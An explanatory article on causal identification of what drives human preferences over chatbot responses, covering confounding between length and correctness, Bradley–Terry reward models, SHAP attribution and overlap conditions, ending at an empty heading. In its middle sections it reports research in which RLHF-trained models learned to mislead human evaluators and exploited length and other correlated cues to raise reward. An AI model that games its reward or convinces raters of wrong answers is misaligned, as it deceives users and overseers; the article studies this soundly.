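# Causal identification of what drives human preferences over model outputs

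## What does it mean for an attribute to cause a preference?

Developers of AI chatbots train their models partly on human choices. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices shape how the finished model writes. The choices record which response people preferred, but not why. Research on the causes of human preferences aims to identify which attributes of a response, such as its length, accuracy, tone or use of citations, change what people choose, and by how much. Many of its methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone.

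Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a rater prefers a correct four-paragraph response to a wrong two-sentence one. The rater may have known the answer, or may have known nothing about rice and taken four careful-looking paragraphs as a sign of accuracy. The recorded choice is the same either way. A thousand more pairs like this one would not separate the two explanations, because the longer response would also be the accurate one in every pair.

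In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers preferred the better document about 67% of the time, but a preference for either quality or length could produce that result.

### From choices to a reward model

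A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. The labels come from varied sources, and not all of them are human judgments. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three public datasets. In one, people compared long answers to open questions. Another takes its labels from upvotes on StackExchange. In the third, a language model wrote both responses, and the instructions it was given determined which one was labeled the loser, without any human judgment. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompts, read the outputs of two models and vote.

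People are too slow and too expensive to score every response during training, so developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is a model, usually itself a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

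If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. Because the probabilities depend only on score differences, adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change them.

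The reward model then takes the raters' place in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The formula has no terms for attributes. The score is a function of the whole text, so using anything in the text that helps predict which response the raters preferred will lower the loss, whether or not the raters cared about it.

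### Potential outcomes and confounding

An attribute is a property of a response that can take different levels, such as long or short, correct or incorrect. Saying that length caused a preference means that the rater would have given a different verdict if the same response, with the same facts and tone, had been a different length. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond randomized experiments. Each rater has two potential verdicts on each response, one for the long version and one for the short version, and the causal effect of length is the difference between them. Since the rater reads only one version, one of the two verdicts is always missing.

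Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, carry this over to preference data. Each rater has, in principle, a label for every pair of responses that could have come up, and the dataset contains the label for the pair that did. The individual effect is out of reach, but an average over many raters and responses may not be. For approval, the average effect of length is

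E[approval if long − approval if short],

where both terms refer to the same responses and the same raters. The phrase "everything else the same" carries a lot of weight in this definition. A longer text has to contain extra words, and the words have to be about something, so somebody must decide what counts as changing length alone.

The average above is an estimand, the quantity a study is after. *What Is Your Estimand?* is the title of a 2021 article in the *American Sociological Review* which asks researchers to define this quantity before, and independently of, any statistical model. An estimator is the procedure that turns data into a number meant to approximate it. Keeping the two apart helps, because a precise estimator can aim at the wrong estimand. The obvious estimator for the effect of length takes the average verdict on long responses and subtracts the average verdict on short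 ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call the equivalent calculation for reward models the naive method, and point out that even with unlimited data it does not in general isolate the attribute. They also note that "the effect" can stand for more than one estimand. Shortening the responses that happen to be long may change the average score by a different amount than lengthening the ones that happen to be short, and a study has to pick. (In randomized conjoint experiments the usual pick is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which averages over the other attributes.)

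The naive comparison differs from the causal effect because of confounding, where a difference in outcomes seems to come from one attribute but comes from something that varies along with it. The confounder can be another attribute of the text, as with the rice, or a trait of the rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts on a site where users write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw long answers full of jargon, and they also like detailed answers. Laypeople ask simpler questions and get simpler answers. Part of jargon's apparent effect on approval will then come from who was asking.

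### A worked example

An invented population of responses shows how large the error can get. Each response is long or short, and correct or incorrect. Raters approve of correct responses with probability 0.7 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3, regardless of length, so length has no causal effect on approval.

| Response | Natural frequency | Chance of approval | Frequency if length is random |
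|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Long, incorrect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Short, correct | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Short, incorrect | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Under the natural frequencies, 80% of long responses are correct (0.4 out of 0.5), so raters approve of long responses at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Only 20% of short responses are correct, so their approval rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The naive estimate of the effect of length is therefore 24 percentage points, all of which is due to confounding.

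If a coin flip instead decides the length of each response, correct responses are no more likely to be long than incorrect ones. Half of all responses are correct, so half of the long ones and half of the short ones are too. Approval is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 in both groups, so the gap disappears. The raters have not changed, but the coin has removed the correlation between length and correctness. This is why *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1985) can hold both that correlation does not imply causation and that causal conclusions from a carefully designed experiment are often valid.

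More data of the original kind would not have helped. Even with ten million ratings, the estimate would still be 24 points, with a narrower margin of error. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on preference pairs. For a simplified class of models, it traces reliance on irrelevant features to the distribution of the training pairs, so adding more pairs from the same distribution does not remove it. The paper's remedy, which resembles the coin, is to add pairs of responses that match in quality but differ in the irrelevant feature, and to pick the "winner" of each pair at random.

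In this example, an analyst who had recorded correctness could also compare long and short responses among only the correct ones, and would find 70% approval for both. This works because all four combinations of length and correctness occur (a condition called overlap) and because correctness is the only other attribute correlated with length. Real responses have many more attributes, and most datasets record few of them.

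### Predicting choices, causing choices, causing scores

People often confuse three questions: what predicts raters' choices, what causes those choices, and what causes a reward model's score. In the example, length predicts approval very well but does not cause it.

Most of what researchers know from existing votes concerns prediction. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that, controlling for prompt, model and position on the screen, length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings. The feature weights from first turns also predicted preferences in later turns, but only weakly. They identified the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not vary the length of a response while keeping its content the same, so the association could come from length or from whatever longer responses tend to contain. *The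 Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that, across 105 models, a response from a model scoring ten points higher on a benchmark index had a 53% chance of beating an otherwise identical response. The paper calls its coefficient "a description, not a causal effect", since models with high benchmark scores may also have had more training for conversation.

To show that an attribute causes people's choices, someone has to change it. Yang and colleagues did this by keeping the excellent document in each pair and having the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 pairs they had already seen in the original form. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, which strongly suggests that length affected their choices. With so few lawyers, though, the drop could plausibly be anything from 11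 to 41 points. The researchers also point out that the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of whatever else changed with it.

The causes of a reward model's score have to be identified separately from the causes of human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether length affects the score, using mathematics questions, whose answers can stay correct at almost any length. A language model expands correct answers from about 171 words on average to about 477, and the test checks whether the score changes. If it does, the lengthening affects the reward model's score, regardless of what human raters would have thought.

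The attributes that drive a reward model's scores can differ from those that drive the raters' verdicts, even when the model has learned from honest verdicts. Suppose that, in the invented population, a reward model measures length perfectly but classifies correctness with only 80% accuracy. Take two responses that it classifies as correct, one long and one short. Given the natural frequencies, the long one is correct with probability 0.94 and the short one with probability 0.5, so the best forecast of approval is about 68% for the long response and 50% for the short one. A well-fitted reward model will therefore score the long one higher, and lengthening a response will raise its score, even though the raters never cared about length. This happens because length is a useful clue to correctness for a model that cannot check correctness very well.

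Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a related gap by distinguishing whether an output was correct, whether people judged it correct and what reward it received in training. They used a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes to train a model to answer questions about long passages. Human approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators with three minutes to decide accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training.

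### Rewarding length

A developer who reads the 24-point gap as an effect will be tempted to reward length. If training then makes every response long without changing the error rate, half of the responses will still be correct and approval will stay at 50%. Training that made every response correct would have raised approval to 70%. The correlation would still be useful for selecting responses from an unchanged model. If the developer picked only the long ones, 80% of them would be correct and approval would reach 62%. Training is different because it changes the process that linked length to correctness.

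Something like this happens in practice. When Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on human comparisons of long answers, only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer outputs. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a longer target length. The resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the original reward. However, AI judges made those comparisons and may have their own bias toward length. The tendency has persisted beyond the small models of 2023. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes response length climbing rapidly during RLHF until the developers added a bonus for shorter responses within each group. Verbosity then fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

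Reward models teach more than length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers, but adjusting statistically for length and formatting lowered their win rates by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

Penalizing length also doesn't necessarily make the reward track correctness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) while training a small Llama model. Responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither change occurred in the runs without the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, attribute this kind of damage to the subtraction, because it lets a model raise its reward by being brief whether or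 not it has done the task. They multiply the reward by a length factor instead. Lamparth and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data. Many different reward functions fit the same choices, and a penalty on one attribute leaves the model free to exploit others that are correlated with it.

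## What does SHAP say when attributes are correlated?

Researchers who want to know which attributes raters reward often start with the votes they already have. A popular tool for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine learning models. To use it, researchers score every response on a list of attributes, then fit a model that predicts the preferred response from these scores, called features. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, and each feature's share is its SHAP value. The researchers then rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of these values, ignoring sign.

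*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to study why people prefer one step-by-step explanation to another. The researchers took 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with human votes. Three language models scored the explanations on twelve attributes, and three of the researchers scored a sample by hand. They then trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict the votes from the scores. Correctness was among the top five attributes in all eight combinations of dataset and scorer, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. The paper concludes that people's choices are "strongly driven by" such attributes.

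Some of the other results are harder to accept as facts about people. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against an explanation when GPT-4o did the scoring and in its favour when Gemini or OLMo did, even though the votes were the same. Consistency with the question counted against an explanation under two of the four scorers. Read literally, this would mean that people like explanations that contradict the question. With only 80 questions, some of this may be noise, but correlated attributes can produce odd results even with unlimited data because of how SHAP divides credit among them.

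### The Shapley formula

The rule for dividing credit comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find out what one employee is worth, you compare the profit with and without that person, for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average. With features in place of employees, the formula is

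φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in the group. The value v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the features in S to go on, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the group. The fraction is the group's weight. If the features joined one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the members of S had joined before i. With two features, each one comes first half the time, so both weights are ½. With the twelve attributes of Li and colleagues, there are 2,048 groups to consider for each attribute.

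The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Only Shapley's rule meets all four conditions listed in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024). The shares must add up to the total, a player who never changes the value of any group must get nothing, players who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a player's share in two combined games must be the sum of their shares in each. These conditions apply to v, not the model itself, so a feature that the model ignores can still get credit if it changes v. Whether it changes v depends on what it means for a feature to be absent.

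### Two ways for a feature to be absent

A fitted model needs a number in every slot, so the software has to put something in place of the features outside the group. The two usual choices both take an average over many responses:

- Conditional: v(S) is the average prediction over responses that share the known features.
- Marginal (or interventional): v(S) is the average prediction when the known features stay fixed and the absent ones take their values from all responses, whether or not those responses share the known features.

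Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but it is hard to compute, so they suggested the marginal average as an approximation. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for decision trees, use the marginal average by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The two versions agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), so they usually differ for attributes of responses, which are rarely independent.

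The invented population from the previous section shows the difference. Long responses are correct 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, and raters care only about correctness. Suppose a model has learned exactly how the raters behave, so it predicts approval as 0.3 + 0.4 × correct, where "correct" is 1 or 0. Length is one of the model's features, but the model doesn't use it. The prediction for a long, correct response is 0.70 and the average prediction is 0.50, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.20 among the features.

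| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long and correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The only difference is in the second row. The conditional version averages over long responses, most of which are correct, so learning that a response is long raises the expected prediction to 0.62. The marginal version sets length to "long" but draws correctness from the whole population, and the prediction stays at 0.50. The conditional SHAP values are therefore

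length: ½ × (0.62 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.70) = 0.06

correctness: ½ × (0.70 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.14.

The marginal version gives 0 to length and 0.20 to correctness.

Over the whole population, the mean absolute SHAP value under the conditional version is 0.06 for length and about 0.16 for correctness. On a bar chart, the bar for length would be more than a third as tall as the bar for correctness, although neither the model nor the raters use length. Rozenfeld shows that in a linear model with two features, the credit given to an unused feature is proportional to its correlation with the feature the model does use. The correlation here is 0.6. If it were perfect, length would get half of the 0.20.

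If nobody had checked the answers, an analyst would have to leave correctness out of the features. The best forecast from length alone is 0.62 for a long response and 0.38 for a short one. These are 0.12 above and below the average, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to length, giving +0.12 for a long response and −0.12 for a short one. The conditional and marginal versions agree because there are no other features to average over. The gap between the two attributions is the 24 points of the naive comparison, so SHAP reproduces the original confounding in full.

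### The dispute over the marginal version

Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal average as a shortcut, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it is the right quantity. They say that explaining a prediction means asking how the output would change if someone set some of the inputs to particular values. A program's inputs cause its output, however the attributes they represent are related in the world. Changing the number entered for length does not change the number entered for correctness. The other inputs should therefore keep their ordinary distribution, as they do in the marginal average. The conditional average shifts their distribution as if someone had only observed the length, so it mixes the influence of length with that of whatever tends to accompany it.

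In Janzing and colleagues' simplest example, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Conditional SHAP gives the ignored input half the credit. They also ran simulations and tests on smartphone sensor data, using linear models, and found larger errors with conditional SHAP. These tests can't settle the dispute, because they define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal SHAP value. Someone who thinks correlated features should share credit would reject that definition.

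A more serious objection is that the marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Rozenfeld, who prefers the marginal version, gives the example of mixing age and driver's licence status from different people, which produces licensed drivers under 16. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such inputs can give misleading results when features are highly correlated. For response attributes, the equivalent might be a one-sentence explanation with a top score for completeness. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

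If every long response in the invented population were correct and every short one incorrect, the formulas 0.3 + 0.4 × correct and 0.3 + 0.4 × long would make identical predictions for every response in it. Both would fit the votes equally well, so details of the fitting software would determine which one the analyst gets. Marginal SHAP would give all the credit to correctness under the first formula and all of it to length under the second. Conditional SHAP would split the credit equally under both, which is stable but only reflects the fact that the two attributes always occur together.

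*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes models that earlier researchers deliberately built to have this problem. The models relied entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race for realistic inputs but behaved differently for unrealistic ones, and marginal SHAP gave the sensitive attribute no credit. The paper proposes a compromise in which the analyst still sets the known features by intervention but averages only over inputs that look realistic. This protects the explanation from the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs, but it cannot supply the missing votes on short, correct responses.

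All four combinations occur in the original population, so the marginal version arguably describes the model correctly. The choice of version is still an assumption, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From SHAP values to raters

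Even a correct description of the model does not establish what caused a rater's choice. To identify those causes, the analyst has to separate the effects of correlated features, account for unmeasured attributes, and show that findings about the model also hold for the people whose votes it predicts. The marginal version of SHAP can help with the first task if the necessary combinations of features occur in the data and the model has learned how each feature matters, but it does not address the other two.

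Length received 0.12 because attributes were omitted. A badly measured attribute causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an AI judge supplies the correctness scores and, like the imagined reward model in the previous section, is right only 80% of the time. A long response that the judge marks as correct then has a predicted approval of about 0.68, partly because of its length. Of the 0.18 above average, marginal SHAP assigns 0.09 to length and 0.09 to correctness. This describes the fitted model accurately, since the model uses both features equally, but the raters don't care about length. Most published rankings rely on automatic scores, so errors like this are probably common.

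Something similar may have happened in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), which measured how well small reward models predicted people's choices on training pairs and on unseen pairs. The study then used conditional SHAP on a second model to find which features went with good or bad performance. The features included 84 for each response, along with information about the users. In one dataset, SHAP linked poor performance on unseen pairs to users with no more than a secondary education. The researchers could not find a difference in these users' English proficiency or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had come from a second wave of recruitment. The education feature may therefore have stood in for the way the dataset was put together. Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results are associations and not causal estimates.

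The remaining problem is that SHAP explains the fitted model, while the question is about the rater. When marginal SHAP combines the length of one response with the correctness score of another, it runs the model on that combination even though no rater has read such a response. Janzing and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to the number that the program returns, which is "not a property of the external world". *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, gives a similar warning. It recommends SHAP for explaining what a model is doing, but cautions against using it to decide which features to change in order to alter an outcome.

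This affects how to interpret the finding that correctness and plausibility drive preferences. Li and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that sounds right, whether or not it is true. Raters who could not check the mathematics might choose entirely by plausibility. Correctness would still help to predict their choices if correct explanations tend to sound right and the plausibility scores are imperfect. Raters who checked every step and chose entirely by correctness could produce a similar ranking. A developer would want to know which kind of rater cast the votes, because training on the first group's votes would reward a model for sounding right.

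### What a causal graph adds

Several variants of SHAP try to do better by using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains, for example, that asymmetric Shapley values use only the groups of features that fit the causal order. A cause therefore always joins before its effects and gets credit for whatever it brings about through them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the graph to replace the conditional average with the average that would result from an intervention, and distinguishes a feature's direct effect from its indirect ones. Other methods, such as the one in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), give credit to the arrows instead of the features.

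For the long, correct response, the result depends heavily on the graph:

| Assumed graph | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Length affects correctness (asymmetric values) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Correctness affects length (asymmetric values) | 0 | 0.20 |
| A common cause affects both (causal Shapley values) | 0 | 0.20 |

The first graph might be true if writing out more steps helps a model get the answer right. In the third, the common cause could be the skill of the model that wrote the response, if better models write longer and more accurate responses. All three graphs fit the same population and the same fitted model, so the analyst cannot determine from either which row to use. Rozenfeld shows that ordinary conditional SHAP is the average of the first two rows, which gives the earlier values of 0.06 and 0.14. In his view, conditional SHAP therefore treats a correlation as causation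 in both directions at once.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that attributions can mislead even about a feature uncorrelated with the outcome. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in the breakfast, but the breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. The standard calculation still treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is because, among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to be ill, since the food already explains the reading.

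The same pattern could occur with model responses. Suppose a response's length is made up of substance and filler, and raters like substance and don't mind filler. If the features are length and filler, filler will get negative credit, because at a given length more filler means less substance. This could partly explain the strange signs in Li and colleagues' results, though nobody has tested it.

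*cc-Shapley* addresses this by treating the other features as if someone had set them, rather than as observed. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates then get no credit. But the method still treats the feature of interest as observed, so it doesn't remove ordinary confounding. In the invented population, with a common cause behind length and correctness, the formula would still give length 0.06. Martin and Haufe also have to assume that the graph is known and omits no hidden common causes. They note that observations alone do not generally reveal the causal structure.

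*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the graph from the data instead of asking an expert for it. The method starts with a line between every pair of features and deletes a line when a statistical test finds the pair independent, possibly after taking other features into account. It then uses the pattern of deletions to work out the direction of some of the remaining lines. Others can stay undirected, so the output generally represents a set of possible graphs, each with its own estimates of the effects. If length and correctness were the only features, the method would have no way to direct the line between them. More features might help, but an unrecorded common cause, such as the skill of the writing model, can make this kind of search draw arrows between features that don't affect each other.

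### A preference model with four added features

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combined a reward model with SHAP and LIME, a related method that perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of about 169,000 response pairs, each with one response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They tried ten language models as reward models, first with the text alone and then with four added features: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and similarity in meaning to the prompt.

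The best model chose the right response in 72% of pairs with the text alone and in 83% with the four features. Its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Oprea and Bâra ranked the four features by adding them one at a time and did not use SHAP.

| Model input | AUC | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
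| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

These gains measure improvements in prediction. The text already determines a response's length, so the gain from adding length shows that the model had not extracted it well. It doesn't show how much people care about length. The paper also argues that interactions between the features influence preference learning. But the four separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, while the joint gain is 0.10, which looks more like the features contain overlapping information than like they reinforce each other. This is only a hint, because gains in AUC need not add up. The refusal feature is also a doubtful measurement, because it flagged 72% to 73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses and so probably caught many that weren't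 refusals.

Oprea and Bâra applied SHAP to the individual words in one pair of responses to a user who says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol. In the rejected one, the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. The word "alcohol" got a SHAP value of +0.72 in the chosen response and +0.14 in the rejected one, where "drink" got −0.14. From this pair and a second one that they examined with LIME, they conclude that the model responds to supportive framing and safety in context, not to isolated keywords.

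That is a reasonable guess about how the model treated these responses, but two pairs are very few for a general conclusion. Words are also highly correlated features. In the chosen response, "using" received exactly the same value as its neighbour "mindfulness", and "deep" the same as "breaths". The software may have treated each phrase as a block and split the credit evenly, since "using" is unlikely to have mattered as much as "mindfulness" by itself. The values also describe the reward model, so they don't show why people preferred the first response. Those people may have liked its advice or disliked the cheerfulness of the other one. Oprea and Bâra call for future work with causal inference "to further disentangle the factors underlying human preference".

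### Describing models and suggesting hypotheses

SHAP is useful when the goal is to understand the fitted model. If a company filters responses with a model that takes length and toxicity as inputs, marginal SHAP can show how far each input moved a particular score, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. SHAP can also expose faults, such as the recruitment wave that Verhoeven and colleagues came across, which a dataset's builders would want to know about whatever its cause. For a reward model that reads raw text, though, SHAP on a list of attributes describes a second model fitted to imitate or predict the first. Checking whether the reward model itself responds to an attribute requires rewriting responses and scoring them again.

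SHAP can also help researchers choose which attributes to study next. A conjoint experiment, which randomizes several attributes at once, can include only a limited number of them, and ranking attributes by their SHAP values on existing votes is a sensible way to choose. A high rank is a stronger reason to include an attribute than a low rank is to leave one out, because an attribute that hardly varies in the existing responses will get little credit even if raters care about it a great deal. For example, if every response in a dataset were polite, politeness would have a SHAP value of zero.

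## How far can existing preference data answer the question?

Researchers can sometimes use existing votes to identify what influenced raters, though not with SHAP. Economists and epidemiologists often estimate effects from data that nobody randomized, and they have worked out the conditions under which this is valid. Those conditions are demanding for preference data, and researchers can't tell from the votes alone whether they hold.

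### The conditions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two responses together as a treatment that a rater receives, and the vote as the outcome. Three conditions then let an analyst read effects from the recorded votes:

- Consistency: the recorded vote is the one this rater would give to this prompt and this pair of responses.
- No unmeasured confounding: nothing outside the data influences both what raters see and how they vote.
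- Overlap: every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of occurring.

Consistency sounds trivial, but it can fail if the same text reaches some people word by word and others all at once, and the dataset doesn't record which. If all three hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the average vote all raters would give if they saw prompt x with responses y and y′, and the right side is the average vote of the raters who did see them.

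Overlap cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because most pairs in a dataset have only one rater and almost all possible responses never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of underlying attributes determines how much a rater likes a response. Two texts with the same attributes then count as the same treatment, and overlap has to hold only among the attributes. Even this is hard to satisfy, because complete responses are rarely succinct and questions about work rarely get an informal answer.

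The assumption also makes it hard to decide how many attributes to include. Leaving out something that matters to raters biases the estimates, so a longer list is safer. But ten yes-or-no attributes already allow 1,024 kinds of response and more than a million kinds of pair. Analysts usually handle this with a regression that adds up a separate effect for each attribute, so the estimates for combinations nobody rated depend on the assumption that the effects add up.

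Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how thin overlap affects a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. They picked the winner of each pair with a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, so the true causes were known. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated, and tested them on new pairs.

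| Correlation in the training pairs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The second row falls by almost seven points, but the first hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would miss the drop. Some of the gap between the rows has another cause, since the gap is five points even without any correlation in training. Still, the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third column is roughly what an ordinary training run would get.

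### Raters who write their own prompts

On most public sites, the person who votes also wrote the prompt, which is why the medical experts in the earlier example confounded the effect of jargon. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes differences in how generous people are, because the same person judges both. It doesn't remove the confounding, because raters still decide, through their prompts, which comparisons end up in the data.

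Suppose experts are 20% of raters, and jargon raises a response's chance of winning by 20 points with experts and lowers it by 10 points with everyone else. Averaged over all raters, the effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points. Now suppose 80% of the pairs that differ in jargon come from experts' prompts, because other raters' prompts rarely produce jargon. Comparing responses within pairs gives an average effect of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = +14 points. A developer would conclude from this that people like jargon, even though it makes most raters less likely to choose a response.

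Something similar happens with toxic language. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. Toxicity in the prompt was the strongest predictor of toxicity in the response, and people who wrote toxic prompts also rated toxic responses higher. The people who mind toxicity least therefore supply a disproportionate share of the evidence about it. Toxic responses also got lower ratings on average but had better odds of being the top-rated response in their conversation, so even the sign of the association between toxicity and preference depended on how the researchers defined preference.

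Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a severe case with the HH-RLHF dataset. Raters chose the more helpful response in the part of the dataset with requests for help, and the more harmless response in the part with attempts to elicit harmful behavior. Each type of prompt is therefore always paired with the same objective. To vary how often prompt type and objective matched, they used an augmented version of the dataset with synthetic votes for the missing combinations, such as votes for the more helpful response to a harmful request.

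When the rater's objective always matched the type of prompt in the training data, all three reward models got less than 55% of the mismatched cases right. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. The best model was trained against an adversary, a second network that predicted the rater's objective from the reward model's internal representation of the text. Training the reward model to make those predictions fail removed information about the type of prompt from its representation. This helped considerably when the training data included some mismatched examples, but not when it had none. All three models were also given each rater's objective, which real datasets seldom record.

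### The price of correlation

Even if someone measured every relevant attribute and no rater confounded anything, correlated attributes would make the estimates less precise. In a linear regression on two attributes with correlation ρ, the variance of each coefficient is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times what it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. The reason is that only the part of length that correctness doesn't predict can tell the analyst anything about length itself, and that part is a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation. In the invented population of the first section, where half the responses are long and half are correct, the useful cases are the long, incorrect responses and the short, correct ones.

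| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Share of useful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.5% |

At the example's correlation of 0.6, an analyst would need only about 60% more ratings to get the same precision as with no correlation. At 0.95, they would need ten times as many. This problem is easier to deal with than an unmeasured confounder because more data helps. At a correlation of 1, there are no useful cases, so overlap fails and no amount of data would be enough.

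With more than two attributes, ρ² becomes the share of one attribute's variation that all the others predict, and the multiplier is called the variance inflation factor. When this factor is high, analysts often combine the attributes. Kyrychenko and colleagues had separate scores for reasoning and nuance but multiplied them because they were too highly correlated. The combined score was the strongest predictor of ratings, but the regression can't show whether people liked the reasoning or the nuance.

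### Comparing responses to the same prompt

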